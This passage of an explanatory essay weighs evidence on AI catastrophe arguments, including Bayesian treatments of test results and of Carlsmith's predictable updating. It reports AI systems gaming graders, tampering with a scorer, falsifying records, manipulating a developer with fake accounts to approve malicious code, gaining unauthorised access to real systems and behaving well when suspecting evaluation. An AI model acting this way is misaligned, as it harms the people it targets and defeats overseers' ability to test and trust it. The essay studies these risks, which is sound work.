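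| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was influenced much more by the grader's apparent preference. The documents had to describe the grader and the leadership as having opposing preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might have attributed it to everyone else.

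These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the experiments covered a narrow set of programming tasks. The late version had also broken its promise nearly as often before reading any of the documents. The main change was therefore that it became honest once it believed honesty would earn a good grade.

A model may pursue a good grade without aiming to harm anyone. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model might stop doing what its developers want when nobody is grading it, and in an extreme case might try to seize control of the grading. The July agents did try to tamper with their scorer. But to predict an outcome as bad as extinction from this behaviour, one still needs an argument about systems that nobody has built.

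In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported. The model was willing to manipulate a stranger, but again it did so during an exercise.

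### Whether they could take control

The third premise, that such systems could take control of the future, is the least supported by observation. Wijk and colleagues think that the July agents achieved things together that one agent probably couldn't have achieved alone. But during the week the researchers studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

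AI that speeds up AI research could make this premise more plausible by helping to build much more capable successors. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from this source was low for the models Anthropic had in July, but those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing it would be evidence that more capable systems are coming. Whether those systems could overpower everyone also depends on how people would respond, which nobody has observed.

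### Evidence that the danger is low

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July models to be low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes that this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities will become a weaker reason as the models improve.

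The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief, and they relied on the company's internal report rather than testing the models themselves. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

The document they reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is itself a long argument with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment that the company has not noticed is very unlikely. Some of the claims back one another up, so the conclusion could still be right if one of them were wrong. But someone who distrusts the case for catastrophe because it has many steps should be similarly careful with this case for safety.

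The rate of AI incidents depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as serious. However, only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. By contrast, over 90% of the agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face soon joined the attack. These agents weren't typical, because they had already broken the rules by using the board. Neither figure shows how often an AI agent would misbehave if it had a good opportunity in ordinary use.

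### Tests that a model recognises

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden goals that would lead it to harm people. Suppose also that a model with such goals misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, while a model with good goals passes 99% of the time. If the model could never tell it was being tested, a pass would lower the reader's estimate from 10% to about 5%. But if it suspects a test 96% of the time, it will pass 98% of the time even with hidden goals, so a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.9%.

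The real situation may be less bleak than this example. A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily behaving well for that reason, and a model with good goals might notice the same clues. A model that can't tell tests from real use may also have to behave well in both, at least until it gets an opportunity that no tester could have staged.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make bad behaviour weaker evidence. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An agent that believes this may do things it wouldn't do to real people. Even the researchers closest to the models can find it hard to tell whether suspicion explains a model's behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about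 whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

### Danaher on hidden hostility

About a decade before these tests, the legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, asked what follows if good behaviour can never show that an AI is safe. Bostrom had argued that the obvious precaution, testing an AI thoroughly in a sealed environment before releasing it, might fail because a hostile system might understand that it was being tested and behave well until humans could no longer stop it. He called this the treacherous turn.

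Danaher compares Bostrom's reply with sceptical theism, a defence of belief in God. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. Critics of religion conclude that a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists answer that humans know too little to tell whether the suffering serves some greater good. Both replies appeal to the limits of human understanding to reject an inference from how things seem to how they are.

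Critics say this answer would also leave sceptical theists unable to make ordinary moral decisions. If they found a bleeding child tied to a tree, they would have to wonder whether the child's suffering served some greater good. Danaher thinks belief in the treacherous turn could cause a similar problem, though only in people's dealings with AI. A hostile system might hide its abilities as well as its goals, so when he was writing, no one could rule out that Google's self-driving car was already hiding both. One could reject the idea as absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, or conclude that people should shut down AI research immediately. Danaher endorses neither conclusion. He wants people to settle how likely a scenario must be before they take it seriously.

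Supporters of the catastrophe argument don't have to treat both good and bad behaviour as confirmation. If they did, his objection would be very damaging, because nothing could count against the argument. In the example above, the model fails 2% of the time if it has hidden goals and 1% of the time if it doesn't, so a failure would raise the reader's credence from 10% to about 18%. A pass must therefore lower it, though only slightly because the test is poor. A better test would change it more.

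The hypothesis of hidden hostility also predicts more than good behaviour in tests. A hostile model should act differently when it believes nobody is checking, and models that are still bad at deception should sometimes try it and get caught. Højmark and colleagues showed that researchers can test predictions of this kind. They trained one version of an open model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in around 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned.

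Bostrom also imagined a system clever enough to disguise its internal workings. If a system could fool every test, each result would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The July agents were far from able to do this. Some of them falsified parts of their own records, but the cases Wijk and colleagues found were obvious small-scale trials. Tests may therefore be better evidence about today's models than about the later models that the catastrophe argument mainly concerns.

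### Expecting to be more worried later

Some people give little weight to arguments about future AI but would take the danger seriously if they saw AI systems do serious harm. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith observed that people can accept an argument about AI on reflection without feeling that the danger is real, and that the feeling may come once they see the technology up close. He argued that people who expect to be more worried when the evidence is vivid should be more worried already.

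Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of a serious AI incident in the next three years at 40%. The reader expects to move to 20% if there is an incident and to stay at 5% if there isn't. On average, the reader's future credence will be

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

These figures are inconsistent with a present credence of 5%. To see why, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 of which end in catastrophe. The reader can divide them into futures with and without an incident, but the catastrophes in the two groups still have to add up to 50. This is one consistent way to divide them:

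| In the next three years | Futures | Futures that end in catastrophe | Credence the reader should then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | 400 | 44 | 11% |
| No serious incident | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% (now) |

A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a reader puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% and sees a 40% chance of an incident in the next three years that would justify raising it to 20%. If three quiet years would still leave them at 5%, their credence today should be 11%. To stay at 5% now, they must be willing to become less worried if nothing happens. By the same rule, someone at 5% can't think it more than 10% likely that the evidence will one day justify a credence of 50%, because a tenth of 50% is already 5%.

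People who expected something like the attack on Hugging Face should already have allowed for most of it in their estimates, so it needn't make them much more worried. People who thought it very unlikely have more to reconsider. Direct proof of the third premise would come too late to act on, because a system would already have taken permanent control.

The rule applies only to changes of mind that a person expects to be justified. Someone who knows that a film about a plane crash will make them afraid to fly has no reason to be afraid now, because the film isn't evidence that flying is dangerous. Likewise, a reader who expects to overreact to a frightening AI incident should ask how much it would move someone with better judgement. The rule applies to worried people too. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and is confident that a few more years of harmless AI would justify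 lowering it to 20%. If they think such years are likely and a large rise in their estimate is very unlikely, they should already be below 40%.
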